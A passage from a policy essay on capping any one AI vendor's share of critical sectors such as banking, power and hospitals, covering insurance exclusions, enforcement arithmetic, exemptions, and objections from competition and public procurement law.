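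Leytes also suggests a gentler measure, which would require a bank that depended heavily on a vendor with a high risk score to hold extra capital. This would discourage concentration without forbidding it, since a bank that gained a great deal from the leading model could still rely on it by holding the extra capital. The measure suits banks better than power companies, because money can absorb a bank's losses but cannot restore electricity.

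The Carnegie Endowment's December paper on AI in critical infrastructure focuses on resilience. Pendleton and colleagues address their recommendations to the US federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies, and draw on established practice for making new technology safer to adopt. They stress that operators can build in safeguards cheaply while installing AI, but may find it prohibitively expensive to reverse course later. A cap would likewise cost far less to impose while the leading vendor runs 5 per cent of a sector than once it runs 80 per cent.

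Insurers are already limiting their own exposure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified dependence on a few foundation models as the only new limit to what insurers can cover. One upstream failure could bring linked claims from many customers, so *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude such losses for now and to track how many customers rely on each model.

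An exclusion in effect caps the insurer's share of the risk at zero and leaves the risk with the hospital or water company, which is less able to bear it. The same paper warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. For the largest losses, it suggests catastrophe bonds, government guarantees and a mutual insurer for the companies that develop the models.

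If insurers covered these losses, their prices could help limit any one model's share, as a cap would. An insurer would have to charge more to cover a model that many of its customers already used, because each additional customer using that model would add more to the insurer's worst-case loss than one using a rarer model. Some operators would then choose the rarer model to save money.

### Running a cap in practice

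To enforce a cap on deployment share, an authority would have to keep a register of the AI models and vendors that the whole sector depends on. This is feasible in finance, where supervisors have already collected contract data from firms across the European Union under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Power and health regulators would have to start with much less data.

The regulator would then have to decide whom to restrain. The simplest method is to forbid a vendor close to the cap from taking on new critical services. This spares existing customers, but it gives the best model to whoever signed first, even if a later customer needs it more. Auctioning the right to use the leading model would solve that problem but require more administration.

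A vendor can also exceed the limit without new customers if its existing customers grow faster than the rest of the sector. Suppose a vendor has 24 per cent of a sector under a 25 per cent cap, and the services that use its model grow by 3 per cent a year while the others stay the same size. The vendor passes the cap in less than two years. If the regulator began to restrict new contracts at 20 per cent, a vendor at that level would take almost ten years to reach the cap through the same growth.

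A 1994 American law bars a bank from taking over a bank in another state if it would then hold more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. A bank may still pass 10 per cent by attracting customers, as JPMorgan Chase did. The law also exempts takeovers of failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan, already the country's largest bank, to buy First Republic during a crisis in 2023.

The same could happen with AI vendors. If four vendors each have 25 per cent of a sector and one goes bankrupt, dividing its customers equally among the other three would raise each to 33 per cent. A regulator would probably have to allow this, because leaving hospitals without a working system would be worse. The rule could permit a temporary breach and set a date by which the share has to come down, or the regulator could set the ordinary cap low enough that the remaining vendors stay within the survival limit.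 For a survival limit of 25 per cent, that would mean a cap of 20 per cent and at least five vendors.

Operators would also need time to comply with a cap. A grid operator that had to replace its control software within a month might cause the kind of blackout the cap was meant to prevent. Britain gave its telecoms companies three years to reduce Huawei's share. A regulator could apply an AI cap to new contracts first, and to existing ones when they came up for renewal.

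Some exemptions are easy to justify. A small water company may be unable to afford a second system, and a vendor whose customers have a tested fallback does less damage when it fails. But exempt services still fail when the model they use fails. If every small hospital were exempt and together they treated 30 per cent of patients, they could all choose the same model and exceed a 25 per cent cap on their own. The regulator should therefore count exempt services towards a vendor's share, even if it does not make them switch. The same precaution might have drawn attention to the Cypriot banks' Greek bonds.

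### Objections from competition and procurement

A cap guarantees customers to weaker vendors. Suppose a sector has only two usable vendors, and a 60 per cent cap forces 40 per cent of the work to the runner-up. Suppose also that the leader's model adds 3 per cent a year to the value of the services that use it, and the runner-up's adds 2.5 per cent. If the runner-up's customers could otherwise only work without AI, it could raise its price until it had taken nearly all of their gain. The operators would then lose 1.2 per cent of the sector's value a year compared with using the leader, instead of 0.2 per cent without the price rise. Most of the difference would become the runner-up's profit. A third good vendor would make such prices hard to sustain, so a cap is much less risky in a market that is already competitive.

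A cap also weakens the leading vendor's incentive to improve its model. A vendor at the cap cannot win more critical services with a better model, and one with a protected 40 per cent share need not fear losing the services it already runs. This objection is weaker for general-purpose models, because AI companies earn most of their money outside critical infrastructure, and stronger for specialised software that only grid operators buy.

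Defenders of a cap can reply that dominance also harms competition. Geer and his co-authors treated Microsoft's monopoly and the insecurity of its software as one problem, because practices that kept customers from leaving also kept the monoculture in place. Rules that made switching easier could reduce concentration without a quota. Outside suppliers provide the AI in 53 per cent of British financial firms' most important AI systems, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). In November 2026 the trade association techUK published a paper on how more competition and a wider choice of suppliers could help the sector grow, and Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes techUK's interest in flexible procurement. But more choice spreads the risk only if customers choose different suppliers,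 and nearly everyone bought Windows even when alternatives were available.

Public procurement rules make it legally difficult to cap one vendor's share. Hospitals, water companies and transport authorities often have to treat all bidders equally and award contracts to the one that offers the best value. A hospital that rejected the best bid because too many other hospitals already used the same vendor could face a lawsuit from that vendor. European procurement law partly solves this by letting a buyer divide a contract into lots and limit how many one bidder may win. A national health service that buys for 200 hospitals at once can use this rule to limit a vendor's share, but the rule does not help when the hospitals buy separately. A government that wanted a cap would therefore have to write it into law or buy centrally.
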